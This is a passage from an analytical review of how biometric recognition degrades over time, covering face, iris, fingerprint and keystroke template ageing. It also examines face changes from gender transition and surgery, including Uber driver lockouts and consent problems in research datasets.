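By contrast, in another study they cite, the network ArcFace accepted 98.3% of genuine pairs at the same FMR in a collection of 7,473 Indian children, even with a six-year gap. ArcFace did worse than MagFace on their own collection, so better software can't explain the difference. They suggest that the children's ethnicity or the mix of ages may explain it, but neither study establishes the cause. The decline in the table was measured with one program on one group of mostly White American children, and other systems may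 reach the same error rate years earlier or later.

NIST's border data cover many more people and include teenagers. Grother, Ngan and Watson describe a database of 1.6 million photographs of air travellers, balanced by sex and age group, and 3.8 million searches with later photographs. Programs did best on people aged 30 to 60 at enrolment and had higher error rates for teenagers. With Panasonic's 2023 program, misses rose only slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrolment.

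Face recognition found men more easily than women, except in the teenage years. Grother and colleagues highlight miss rates of 15.5% for females and 22.3% for males for a 2024 program from Clearview AI, apparently with photographs taken ten years apart. These figures most likely belong to people who enrolled as teenagers, because the males did worse. A boy's photograph from age 12 is often useless by 22, while one from 22 usually still works at 32. A single renewal period for everybody will therefore be either shorter than adults need or too long for teenagers.

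### How strangers' scores change with age

In *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?*, Albiero, Bowyer and colleagues (2019) tested three neural networks on about 53,000 photographs from MORPH, a collection assembled from public records. They looked at impostor scores, which measure how similar a network rates photographs of two different people. Among people aged 16 to 29 and 30 to 49, average impostor scores fell slightly as the age difference between the two people grew. Among people aged 50 to 70, they stayed level.

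Suppose a man enrolled at 25 and is now 35. His template still shows a 25-year-old, so on average 25-year-old strangers resemble it slightly more than 35-year-old strangers do. His genuine scores fall as he ages, but the risk that someone his own age passes as him probably falls a little too. Average scores are only weak evidence of this, because false matches come from the few highest impostor scores.

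The effect of age difference also makes some published false match rates look better than they should. Deb and colleagues set their thresholds using all the impostor pairs in each collection (11.1 billion in Pinellas), including pairs of a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. If the false match rate averaged over all these pairs is 0.01%, the rate will be higher among strangers of the same age and sex, who are also the people most likely to borrow someone's passport.

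As a population ages, false matches can increase even if everyone's template is new. Albiero and colleagues found that impostor scores were highest on average in the oldest group, which was the main reason the three networks were generally less accurate for older people. ArcFace, the most accurate of the three, accepted at least 99.9% of genuine pairs in every age group at an FMR of 0.01%, but it needed a higher threshold for the oldest group. An operator who leaves the threshold alone as users age will admit more impostors. An older, simpler matcher had the most trouble with the youngest group, so this pattern depends on the software.

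### From police photographs to other cameras

Police photographs, taken while an attendant tells the person where to look, show how faces change over a decade. The people in them have been arrested repeatedly, and 83% of those in Pinellas are male. Grother and colleagues note that drug use can speed up facial ageing. A sheriff's office that took photographs from 1994 to 2010 probably also changed its cameras, which would add to the apparent ageing. The recorded ages can also be wrong. Albiero and colleagues found conflicting birth dates for 1,708 of the 13,119 people in the MORPH dataset, including six for one person.

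For border control, NIST's tests on travellers' photographs are better evidence than tests on police pictures, though the results still depend heavily on the camera. In NIST's 2021 test, photographs from self-service kiosks often produced error rates above 20%, even with the more accurate algorithms, because people looked down or stood partly outside the frame. Phone owners are close to the camera and want recognition to work, but they hold the phone at many different angles.

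Camera angle had a large effect in the BEZ results. When Schulz and colleagues compared pictures that different studio cameras took at the same moment, the first commercial matcher wrongly rejected 17% of people seen from 45 degrees below and 7% of those seen from 45 degrees above, in most cases because the software couldn't make a template. With the same matcher and threshold, nearly three years of ageing had caused no rejections.

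Street cameras often film people from above and without their cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000 for cooperative uses such as phones and passport checks, depending on conditions, and describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. Poor images also mean that less ageing is needed to make a match fail. With the new matcher in the Pinellas study, a bad angle that lowers a score by one standard deviation has the same effect as seven years of ageing, so the ten-year figure from police photographs doesn't apply to a street camera.

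## Why long-term studies of fingerprints and irises disagree

Engineers long assumed that irises, unlike faces, do not change with age. A 1994 patent by John Daugman, a pioneer of iris recognition, described the iris pattern as essentially unchanging over a person's life, and some vendors promised that one enrolment would last a lifetime. From 2009, researchers at the University of Notre Dame published measurements that contradicted this. NIST responded in 2013 with far more data from working systems, and found no widespread iris ageing.

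Most iris software turns a picture of the coloured ring around the pupil into a string of bits. The Hamming distance between two such strings is the share of bits that differ. It is about 0.5 for two different eyes and much closer to 0 for two good pictures of the same eye. The system accepts a person when the distance is below the threshold.

### Four years in one studio

*Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse in ICE 2006* (Baker, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011) used images of 23 people's eyes, taken from 2004 to 2008 with the same camera in the same studio. After discarding images that were blurred or in which the iris was badly covered, the researchers compared pairs taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart. False rejections were about 150% more common in the long-interval pairs with the researchers' own version of a public program,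 70% with the commercial program VeriEye, and 40% with a program from the University of Cambridge. Match scores between different people's eyes did not change.

With the first program, the average distance rose for 42 of the 46 eyes. A person's two eyes aren't independent evidence, but the distance must have risen for both eyes in at least 19 of the 23 people, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A change in studio conditions that affected everyone could easily produce this result.

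Baker and colleagues looked for such a change by checking contact lenses, eyelids, the camera, the lighting and pupil size, and concluded that none of these explained the increase. Their case against pupil size is the weakest. Eyes whose pupils differed more over the long interval also tended to have a larger rise in distance, with a rank correlation of 0.217. The researchers considered this too small to matter, but among 46 eyes it is on the edge of statistical significance, so pupils may well explain part of the increase. They argued that one counterexample was enough to refute a promise of lifetime enrolment, but did not claim to know that the iris itself had changed.

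Newspapers reported a 153% increase in false non-matches over three years, based on a later Notre Dame collection. According to Grother and colleagues, the comparison involved 32 people, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose from 9.6% to 24.3%, with an uncertainty range of 80% to 307% for the increase. The 9.6% rate was for pictures taken in the same semester, which suggests that many of the pictures were hard to match for reasons other than aging.

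### Nine years of border crossings

NIST's main estimate of iris ageing comes from 7,876 NEXUS travellers who had used the border gates at least 40 times over four to nine years. Grother and colleagues found that the average Hamming distance rose by 0.0000008 a day, or about 0.003 in ten years. One traveller's distances typically vary between visits with a standard deviation of 0.04, and ageing would take about 137 years to add that much at the estimated rate. NIST based its projection that irises remain usable "over decades" on this estimate, though the researchers called the rate provisional.

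Distances rose for some travellers and fell for a roughly equal number. Such differences can increase errors even when the average distance stays the same, but Grother and colleagues also found that the overall spread of distances stayed constant. That is reassuring, although the gates' logs omit high distances, which limits how much the recorded spread could grow.

NIST also ran modern programs on 3.5 million images of 622,464 people, collected in the field over about six years, and again found no general upward trend. NIST had the images and could count misses, so this result isn't affected by the gates recording only successful matches.

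### What the border logs leave out

Bowyer and Ortiz (2015), in *Critical examination of the IREX VI results*, argued that several features of NIST's main analysis led it to underestimate the ageing rate. The NEXUS logs contain no distances above 0.27, the highest the gates accepted, and they mix first, second and third attempts. The gates also stopped searching at the first enrolled eye that matched, so a few entries belong to the wrong person.

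The wrong matches are too few to matter much. The critics estimated hundreds among 5.7 million entries, and Grother and colleagues replied that the correct number was in the tens. Even several hundred would be less than 0.02% of the data.

Repeat attempts are a more serious problem. Suppose a traveller's eye has aged, and the first picture gives a distance of 0.30. The gate rejects it and records nothing. The traveller opens the eye wider, the second picture gives 0.24, and the gate records that. The log therefore understates the decline, though it still shows some decline if the traveller used to get 0.15. Grother and colleagues answer that an eye that matches seconds later is still recognisable, and that they were asking whether the iris lasts. An airport manager would also want to know how many travellers now need a second attempt, but NIST could not tell, because it received the attempt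 numbers only in 2015.

Ortiz (2015), working with Bowyer, examined a fuller version of the logs, with 8.9 million crossings. Successful second attempts had clearly higher distances than successful first attempts. If the first failures had been due to chance, such as a blink, the second pictures should have been about as good as anyone's. Some travellers evidently have a problem that persists from one picture to the next.

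The fuller logs also reveal changes in how the gates worked:

- The gates normally tried the right eye only if the left had failed, but for a time they matched both eyes independently. The recorded right-eye distances therefore changed between periods even if no eye did. NIST's model had one fixed adjustment for the difference between left and right, which can't correct for this.
- The operator tightened the threshold several times as the database grew. Each time, more high distances disappeared from the logs, which would lower the recorded average and hide some ageing.
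- Travellers' use of the 69 kiosks shifted over the years, and lighting may differ between kiosks.

Ortiz shows that the data violate several of the model's assumptions, but doesn't provide a corrected ageing rate. Only a very large error would change the conclusion for the average traveller. Even if the logs missed nine-tenths of the true rise, the average distance would increase by only about 0.03 in ten years, less than the usual variation between visits. The logs are much weaker evidence about the few people whose irises change quickly, because those people may drop out of the data.

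### Pupils, lighting and the definition of ageing

When a pupil widens, the iris around it gets narrower and its texture bunches up. Recognition software stretches the image of the iris back to a standard width, but the tissue doesn't stretch evenly, so two pictures of the same eye with different pupil sizes match less well.

Grother and colleagues ran eight commercial programs on the Notre Dame images and reproduced the rise in errors. They found that pupils were smaller in 2010 and that fewer than a third of the people accounted for most of the errors. When they corrected each distance for the difference in pupil size, the ageing effect mostly disappeared. Their evidence is more detailed for the images from 2008 to 2010 than for the original 23 people.

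The pupils changed far too fast for ageing to be the cause. Between spring and autumn 2009, the median ratio of pupil size to iris size in the Notre Dame images fell by 0.09. In the NEXUS logs, the same ratio falls by about 0.014 per decade as people get older, so the Notre Dame pupils shrank as much in half a year as they would in six decades of ageing. Grother and colleagues blame the room lighting, and say that changing it could have produced the reported 153% increase in minutes. Outside the laboratory, NEXUS travellers' pupils also vary in a yearly cycle, which NIST attributes to the length of the day.

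Bowyer, in *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, used a regression to argue that correcting for pupils hides real ageing. The distance rose by 0.0128 a year without a term for pupil difference and by 0.0051 with one. Both researchers' explanations fit these figures, because the pupil term may have absorbed some ageing or the lighting may have inflated the first estimate. In the border logs, however, adding pupil size had the opposite effect, and pupil size was almost unrelated to elapsed time, so the correction doesn't explain why NIST's rate is so low.

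The remaining 0.0051 a year is still about 17 times NIST's rate. It might be real ageing in that group, or a leftover effect of pupil size. NIST found that distances rise when both pupils are very small or very large, even if they are the same size, and a simple term for the difference in pupil size doesn't capture this.

The dispute is partly over the definition of ageing, since ISO/IEC's definition can include the effect of smaller pupils but NIST's does not. University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging* accepts that NIST could be right about its narrow question while the earlier studies were right about the broader one. Bowyer still wanted NIST to withdraw and redo the report. NIST kept it, and NIST's *IREX VI homepage* (2015) mentions both the published criticisms and the rebuttal.

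The Notre Dame work is good evidence that a system's error rate can rise within a few years even if its camera stays the same, but poor evidence that irises themselves deteriorate. NIST's logs are good evidence that most regular travellers' irises remain recognisable for up to nine years, but they cannot be used to calculate the rate at which people fail to be recognised.

### Why the matching program matters

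A smaller study from Warsaw also found faster change than NIST did. Trokielewicz (2018), in *Linear Regression Analysis of Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, compared 583 pictures of 58 eyes taken over about eight years. With two programs, the distance between pictures of the same eye rose by 0.007 a year, even after the model accounted for differences in pupil and iris size. The study also cites a similar estimate of 0.0077 a year by Sazonova and colleagues. With VeriEye, similarity scores fell by 11.3 points a year, but that model did not include pupil size.

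Elapsed time was statistically significant in all 29 of Trokielewicz's models. This is weaker evidence of ageing than it seems, because most of the pictures were taken in 2003–2004 or 2010–2011, and any difference in conditions between the two periods looks like ageing in a model that doesn't account for it. Trokielewicz also used ordinary regression, which treats comparisons as independent even though many involve the same eye.

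The table puts the estimates on one scale. The last column shows how long the distance would take to rise by 0.04, the normal variation between a NEXUS traveller's visits. Distances from different programs are only roughly comparable.

| Data and analysis | Rise in distance per year | Years to rise by 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NEXUS logs, with pupil size (Grother and colleagues) | 0.0003 | 137 |
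| Notre Dame images, time only (Bowyer) | 0.0128 | 3 |
| Notre Dame images, with pupil difference (Bowyer) | 0.0051 | 8 |
| Warsaw images, two programs (Trokielewicz) | 0.007 | 6 |
| Children's images, OpenIris (Venkataswamy and colleagues) | 0.003 | 12–14 |

The children's study in the last row used one camera model throughout and ran two programs on the same 18,318 images. Over intervals of up to 8.5 years, the FNMR rose from 0.10% to 0.20% with VeriEye and from 0.07% to 0.33% with OpenIris, a free program. Venkataswamy and colleagues concluded that OpenIris showed genuine ageing, while the rise with VeriEye reflected the children's development.

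Their evidence for that contrast is weak. VeriEye's time effect vanished only in a model that combined age at enrolment, age at test and elapsed time, and no such model can separate the effects of these three variables. In every model that avoided this problem, elapsed time mattered for both programs. The declines were also about the same size, roughly half a standard deviation in eight years. The researchers reported a significant difference between the two trends. However, VeriEye measures similarity and OpenIris measures distance, so equal ageing would produce opposite trends unless the researchers reversed one of the scales.

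The two programs often failed on different comparisons. Of 164 failed comparisons, OpenIris alone failed 92, VeriEye alone failed 20, and both failed 52. In 29 of the 92 that only OpenIris failed, it had not found the edge of the pupil, although the images were otherwise acceptable. A new template would not fix that software fault.

The threshold affected the FNMR more than the passage of time did. The FNMR was 2.65% at OpenIris's default threshold, which is meant for adults, and 0.29% at a looser threshold that still kept the false match rate (FMR) at 0.1%. That difference is about nine times the increase in FNMR over the whole study. The researchers chose the looser threshold using the same children's scores, so the FNMR might be slightly higher for another group.

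Small changes in the eye can alter the scores of a program that relies on fine texture without affecting those of a coarser program. Perhaps for this reason, Adam Czajka, who led the Warsaw project, found that more accurate programs seemed more sensitive to ageing. They may still make fewer errors, because their scores start further from the threshold. Researchers who claim that irises do or don't age therefore need to name the program and its threshold.

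### Fingerprints

*Longitudinal study of fingerprint recognition* (2015), by Soweon Yoon and Anil Jain of Michigan State University, is the largest long-term fingerprint study. Yoon and Jain analysed police records of 15,597 people, each with at least five sets of prints taken over at least five years. Genuine scores fell significantly as the interval between prints grew, but accuracy at normal operating thresholds remained stable for up to twelve years because most scores had started high enough to stay above the threshold despite the decline. When either print was of poor quality, the researchers were much less certain that accuracy would hold.

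Harvey and colleagues found that errors did increase, on eight of the ten fingerprint readers for which they reported results. About 200 people took part in each round of collection, and more than 70 in all four rounds. After correcting for the effects of individual visits, the researchers calculated what they call permanence, at a constant false match rate:

permanence = (1 − FNMR after the interval) ÷ (1 − FNMR at the start)

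A permanence of 95% means that the system still accepts 95% as many genuine attempts as it did at the start. After seven years, the results ranged from 92.4% to 100%. Suppose two readers both start with an FNMR of 2%. After seven years, the one with a permanence of 99.5% would have an FNMR of about 2.5%, and the one with a permanence of 92.4% about 9.4%.

All the readers were tested on the same group of volunteers, so most of that gap must come from the equipment and software. On the two readers with a permanence of 100%, genuine and impostor scores didn't overlap at the start or after seven years. Their scores may have fallen too, but not far enough to cause errors. On the other eight, the scores overlapped from the beginning, so any further drop caused more rejections. This explains how Yoon and Jain found falling scores without falling accuracy. Harvey and colleagues concluded that template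 ageing depends on the whole system, not just the finger. Unfortunately for buyers, the researchers' contracts with the vendors prevented them from naming the readers.

Worn skin is a separate problem from slow ageing. Fingerprint software compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Manual work can damage the ridges, and skin loses elasticity with age, so the scanner may find fewer usable points. Harvey and colleagues mention occupational damage and skin disease as possible causes of change, but do not report separate error rates for manual workers or older people. We therefore cannot tell from either study how often those groups should enrol again. If a worker's finger is already worn, a new template from it may be no better than the old one. A practical alternative is to enrol a different finger. When an index finger was unusable, Harvey and colleagues tried the thumb, then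 the other fingers in turn.

### Choosing a re-enrolment interval

For adults who use an iris system regularly, the NEXUS results support keeping a good template for about nine years, but not for life, because nobody has followed the same people for that long.

Venkataswamy and colleagues propose validity periods of 10 to 12 years for children who enrol at seven or older with good images. Their longest interval was 8.5 years, and only 63 children reached it, so a validity period of eight years is a safer conclusion from their data. Children who enrolled at four or five had lower scores throughout than those who enrolled at ten to twelve. The researchers suggest re-enrolling the youngest children once, at ten to twelve.

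A buyer of a fingerprint system needs the vendor's error rates over time at a fixed threshold, because a claim that scores are "stable" isn't enough to work out when people will need to enrol again. Suppose a reader starts with an FNMR of 2% and has a permanence of 95.5% after seven years, as one of Harvey and colleagues' readers did. If the loss is steady and the buyer can tolerate an FNMR of 5%, people would need to enrol again after about five years. With a permanence of 99.5%, they wouldn't need to enrol again within the seven years.

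Replacing equipment can affect iris recognition more than the passage of time. In NIST's iris data, using different cameras for enrolment and recognition raised the average distance by 0.05, as much as about 170 years of ageing at the NEXUS rate. An operator who buys new cameras should measure the error rates again, and may need to re-enrol people even if their templates are recent.

Before calling anyone back for a new template, the operator should find out why rejections have increased. Grother and colleagues distinguish faults the operator can repair, such as a failed camera lamp, from users' behaviour, conditions that require a different design, and permanent changes to the iris. A tremor from Parkinson's disease, for example, may require a design with a shorter exposure. A new template is the right remedy for a permanent change, but it won't fix a camera fault. Grother and colleagues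 also warn against letting people replace their templates without supervision.

To tell these causes apart, the operator has to keep records of scores, image quality and timings, as NIST advises. The NEXUS dispute suggests that the operator should also record failed attempts, attempt numbers, camera identities and threshold changes.

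## Tests on faces changed by gender transition, surgery or injury

Re-enrolling people every few years suits those whose faces change slowly, but hormone therapy can change a face within months and surgery can change it within hours. The steady yearly decline in recognition performance measured on police photographs therefore does not describe the effect of either. Researchers have tested both kinds of change, but the transition studies are small and old, and the main surgery studies use photographs from the web.

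### Hormone therapy

Trans women on hormone therapy take oestrogen, usually with a drug that suppresses testosterone, and trans men take testosterone. Dutch research described by the International Society for Sexual Medicine in *Hormonal Therapy Changes Facial Features in Transgender Patients, Study Finds* found that faces changed within the first year of treatment and may continue to change for at least a year.

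Mahalingam and Ricanek (2013), in *Is the eye region more reliable than the face?*, found that software recognised trans people better from the area around the eyes than from the whole face. Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert (2014), in *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation*, used a larger dataset of more than 1.2 million frames from YouTube videos of 38 people, who had been on hormones for between several months and three years. In rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person comes first, their eye-region method beat two commercial whole-face programs, PittPatt by 76.83% and FaceVACS by 56.23%.

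If those figures are percentage points, PittPatt ranked the right person first in at most 23% of searches and FaceVACS in at most 44%. If they are relative gains, the maximums are 57% and 64%. Either result would be poor for a group of 38 people. According to the review *Periocular biometrics* (2023), the face matchers began to fail after only a few months of therapy.

Hormones probably didn't cause all of these failures. Kumar, Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Robust Transgender Face Recognition*, worked with 29,475 images of 13 people from the same collection, whose videos gave the time since therapy began. They modelled each face as

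x = μ + Aα + Bβ + η

Here x is a list of measurements from the picture, μ is the average over all pictures, α describes the person's stable appearance, β describes the effect of therapy after a given number of months, and η is noise. The matrices A and B turn α and β into measurements, and the program learns both matrices from labelled pictures. By comparing only the stable part, the program reached a rank-1 accuracy of 82.4%, while a simple search for the most similar training picture reached 76.4%.

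The training pictures showed the same 13 people at intervals from the first month of therapy to the 36th, so the simple search had recent pictures to compare with. It still failed about a quarter of the time, and an outdated reference can't explain most of those failures. Blurred home video and weak software are more likely causes, and they would have affected the 38-person study too. The test also doesn't show that the model would work for someone who wasn't in the training pictures.

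Facial hair may explain part of the effect in trans men. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) reports that the neural network ArcFace gives two pictures of the same man a higher score when he has similar amounts of facial hair in both than when he is clean-shaven in one and bearded in the other. A trans man who grows a beard will differ from his enrolment photograph in the same way as any other man who stops shaving.

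Each of the 38 people contributes about 32,000 frames, so the large number of frames adds little certainty. Even if a new program recognised all 38 people, the true failure rate could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. Published tests of current neural networks on people undergoing hormone therapy are hard to find. Rank-1 accuracy can't be converted into an FNMR, because the right person can come first with a score too low to open a gate.

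### Surgery

The first tests on surgery found that face recognition programs often failed to recognize people afterward. *Effect of Plastic Surgery on Face Recognition* (Singh, Vatsa and Noore, 2009) compared photographs of about 500 people before and after operations. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the best of the six programs accepted only 34% of genuine pairs. In a 2010 test of 900 people, the same program ranked the right person first in 54% of searches after surgery, compared with 84% for people who had not had surgery. Other researchers later found duplicates and poor images in the collection, so surgery wasn't the only difficulty.

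Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues (2020), in *Plastic Surgery*, assembled 638 pairs of photographs from before and after surgery that mostly met passport standards. For comparison, they used pairs of photographs of 900 people without surgery from two research collections. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the threshold was 0.57 for a newer version of FaceVACS and 0.36 for ArcFace. Of the surgery pairs, FaceVACS rejected none and ArcFace rejected two, a false non-match rate of 0.31%.

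| Operation | Pairs | Average ArcFace score | Standard deviation | Pairs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | 0.726 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Facelift | 98 | 0.606 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Eyelid correction | 131 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Eyebrow correction | 128 | 0.574 | 0.075 | 2 |
| Nose correction | 174 | 0.569 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Facial bone correction | 107 | about 0.55 | about 0.11 | 0 |

In ArcFace's row, the article prints FaceVACS's average and standard deviation for facial bones, evidently by mistake. The values above are calculated from the article's overall average and its measure of how well genuine and impostor scores separate.

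Scores were much lower after surgery, but most were still well above the threshold. Some of the drop may come from differences between web photographs and research photographs. Rathgeb and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would need two photographs of each patient from before the operation to isolate the effect of surgery.

A stricter threshold could reject many more patients. Across all 638 pairs, ArcFace scores averaged 0.580, with a standard deviation of 0.084. A normal curve with those values predicts an FNMR of 0.4% at the threshold of 0.36, close to the observed 0.31%. At a threshold of 0.45, the same method predicts about 6% for people who had surgery and practically zero for the others. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020) describes a harder surgery test in which neural networks accepted only about half of genuine pairs at an FMR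 of 0.01%. That FMR was a tenth of the one Rathgeb and colleagues used, but the pictures and programs also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

FaceVACS did badly on the transition videos in 2014 and made no errors on the surgery portraits in 2020. Both the software and the picture quality had improved between the tests. The 2020 result doesn't show that the newer version could handle changes from hormone therapy, because nobody was included in that test because of hormones.

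Clinical studies use better-documented patients, but their samples are small. ENT & Audiology News summarises a study of 24 people who had jaw surgery, half with a class II deformity (a receding lower jaw) and half with class III (a protruding one). Software scores differed significantly only when class III patients smiled. *Assessing facial recognition after orthognathic surgery at automated border controls in airports* (2019) tested recognition at real passport gates and called for larger samples.

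Studies of facial feminisation surgery mostly measure whether software classifies the patient as a woman. In *Facial Recognition Neural Networks Confirm Success of Facial Feminization Surgery*, software classified patients as women in 53% of photographs taken before surgery and 98% of those taken after it. Moscarelli, Hu and colleagues (2024) also measured perceived gender in 27 women. These results don't show whether software still recognises the person after surgery. They would matter for identification if an operator used estimated sex to narrow a search, because the search could then skip the patient's old photograph.

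### Injury and illness

There are even fewer data on injury and illness. In the hospital study *A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification*, an app recognised 31 of 32 inpatients, some of them after facial surgery. It failed only on a patient whose face was under a compression bandage. The patients had enrolled shortly before treatment, and their average age was five, so the result is weak evidence of how well the app would match an adult to an old passport photograph.

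*Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy* compared faces reconstructed from CT scans of 70 head and neck cancer patients, each scanned on two dates. Its purpose was to prevent recognition, and faces reconstructed from scans lack the skin colour and hair seen in photographs. None of these studies isolates the effect of large weight change.

### Which features survive, and whom the average hides

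A face carries more identifying information than verification software needs. *How much of a face is a face* tested such software on faces with the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth hidden in various combinations. The software matched 98% to 99.9% of faces with one feature hidden, 47% to 71% with three hidden, and 34% with all four hidden. This may explain why patients usually still match after a single operation but are less likely to match after several changes at once. The comparison is imperfect because a reshaped nose can mislead the software, whereas hiding the nose only removes evidence.

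Before neural networks, many researchers compared faces patch by patch so that the unaltered patches could still match. The area around the eyes worked well for people on hormones because it changed less than the rest of the face. It is a worse choice after brow surgery, which alters that area. Both of ArcFace's rejections in the 2020 surgery test were in the eyebrow group, although many patients had more than one operation. Two failures in 128 are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.5%.

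Facial bone surgery had the largest effect on scores with both programs, and Rathgeb and colleagues note that surgeons often perform it as part of feminisation. FaceVACS gave these patients an average score of 0.933, far above its threshold of 0.57. But the standard deviation was 0.095, compared with 0.007 for people without surgery, so some patients scored far below the average. Of the two feminisation patients shown as examples, one still matched well. The other's score was closer to those of strangers, and FaceVACS changed its estimate of that patient's sex from male to female.

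Large tests of deployed products can miss failures that affect people whose faces have changed. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five products that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 people. It reported results by age, gender, race and skin tone, but not by whether people had transitioned. One product wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, give or take 4.5 points, and the study judged it equitable because every group fell within that margin. If 1% of the participants, about 40 people, had transitioned since their document photograph and the product rejected half of them for that reason, the overall rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

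### Drivers locked out of their accounts

Uber drivers must occasionally take a selfie, which software compares with a photograph on file. CNBC's *Some transgender drivers are being kicked off Uber's app* (2018) reports that Uber deactivated the account of Janey Webb, a driver in Iowa who had uploaded new photographs throughout her transition. Support staff told her that one of them did not match her driving licence. She had kept her photographs on file up to date, but they now conflicted with another reference, the licence. She drove two hours to a support centre, where staff said the deactivation was a mistake, and she lost about three days' work. Uber confirmed the incident and said that drivers can often solve such problems by phone or in the app.

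Three years later, *Uber blocks transgender drivers from signing up* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reported more cases. Adrian Escobedo, a trans man with a moustache and goatee, had a licence photograph from before his transition. He submitted his documents at least 20 times and explained the mismatch to support staff. Uber banned him permanently for fraud and told him he could not appeal. It restored his account the day after the American Civil Liberties Union sent a letter on his behalf. Another driver, Monty Robinson, lost her account after using a form Uber had introduced for trans drivers to update their photographs.

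Uber told the newspaper that it matches photographs to identity documents to prevent fraud. It said it had handled about 1,800 requests to change names or photographs, that such requests are sometimes "misrouted", and that it had trained about a thousand support staff. Five workers showed the newspaper written notices of permanent bans, and none had regained an account through Uber's own appeals process. Nobody has published how many trans drivers passed the checks or how many gave up without complaining.

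It is also unclear how many of the 2021 decisions were made by software rather than staff. Better matching software would not have helped a driver whom a human reviewer rejected. Uber said drivers can choose verification by at least two human experts, according to IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software*, which covers a separate case about race. Human review helps trans drivers only if the reviewer can accept other evidence of identity, since the two photographs may look like different people. Replacing the older document isn't always possible either. According to *Redistributing Harm* (2026), several trans people in India could not update their record in Aadhaar, the national identity system.

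### Photographs taken without consent

Trans people made the videos in the 38-person collection to show one another what to expect from hormones. Karl Ricanek, who led the project at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, wanted face recognition to keep working after hormones changed a person's face. After criticism in 2017, he told journalists that his team had shared only links to the videos, under licences that allowed reuse, and had stopped doing so in 2014.

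Keyes and Austin (2022) checked that account against public records in *Feeling fixes* and found that most of it was wrong. They found no video with a licence that allowed reuse. The university had not treated the project as needing ethical review, and in a 2015 email Mahalingam acknowledged that the team had compiled the videos without the subjects' consent. The team approved all 16 requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries. Full copies of the videos were still online without a password in April 2021.

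Deleting a video did not remove its maker from the collection. In 2015, although 13 videos had already gone offline, Ricanek agreed to send another researcher cropped images from the collection. Keyes and Austin could still reconstruct 29 videos and find names, email addresses or other social media accounts for 17 contributors. They wrote to tell seven people about the collection, and none replied.

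The surgery photographs raise a similar problem. Rathgeb and colleagues gathered their photographs from the web and do not mention patient consent in their article, though they disguise the faces printed there. Other researchers can request the collection, and *EfficientNet-Based Multi-Class Detection of Real, Deepfake, and Plastic Surgery Faces* (2025) used it to train a detector of faked images, a use the patients are unlikely to have foreseen.

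Better data could help companies stop locking people out, but software that recognises someone before and after a transition can also expose that person's past to an employer or the police. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* warns that such a data set could help people target and harm trans people. Unlike a driver who asks Uber to link two photographs, someone in a police search has not agreed to the link.

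Researchers could avoid much of this harm by recruiting volunteers before treatment, photographing them every few months alongside people who are not transitioning, and publishing only the match scores. They would need far more than 38 people, because showing with 95% confidence that the FNMR is below 1% takes about 300 people with no failures.

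## Controlled experiments on typing drift and template updating

People's typing rhythm changes within weeks, so researchers can measure in two months the kind of decline in recognition accuracy that takes years to appear with faces. This makes typing convenient for studying how templates go out of date and what happens when software updates them.

### Eight weeks of typing

In their September 2026 study, Parkinson and colleagues used data from 85 people who typed each of the same 40 passwords four times in a weekly session for eight weeks. The passwords ranged from "action" to "cat@s7Rophic". After removing incomplete and corrected attempts, the researchers had 94,894 samples, each with the press and release times of every key.

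The study compared a template from one week with samples from the same week and from every later week. Genuine comparisons used samples from the template's owner, and impostor comparisons used other people's samples of the same password. Each test used about 51 people for training, 17 others for setting thresholds and 17 more for measuring errors, so none of the four matchers was trained on the people it was tested on. The table shows the matchers' equal error rates (EER).

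| Matcher | Same session | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 7 weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer network | 14.6% | 18.4% | 22.6% | 25.5% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 17.2% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 27.0% |
| Distance measure | 21.0% | 24.2% | 28.3% | 33.1% |
| Recurrent network | 27.2% | 29.0% | 33.4% | 37.1% |

The ranking of the matchers stayed the same at every gap, and the average increase was 1.7 percentage points a week in a mixed-effects model. The first week added 1.8 to 3.8 points, and each later week added an average of 1.1 to 1.5. Part of the first week's increase may just be the difference between any two sittings. Real users seldom log in during the session in which they enrolled, so the one-week figures are a more realistic starting point than the same-session ones.

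Studies of template updating usually report the errors that remain after an update. If the error rate stays at 10%, readers can't tell whether people's typing hardly changed or whether it changed a lot and the update corrected for it. Parkinson and colleagues did not let any matcher learn from the later samples, so they measured how much accuracy declined without updating. Other researchers can now test an update method against that decline.

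Smaller templates may exaggerate the effect of time at the longest gap. A template normally combined five of the owner's recent samples, but a template from week 1 could contain at most three, because the researchers held back one of that week's four for testing. When they used a single sample per template at every gap, the distance measure's EER rose by 7.6 points over seven weeks instead of 12.1. The Transformer network's EER rose by 10.5 points instead of 10.9, so small templates explain little of that increase.

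The passwords were also new to the participants in week 1, and practice changes typing. In *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012) found that without template updating, wrongful rejections fell from session to session while false matches rose. They suggest that owners got used to typing the password and impostors got better at it too. A template recorded after a few weeks of practice might therefore last longer than one from the first day.

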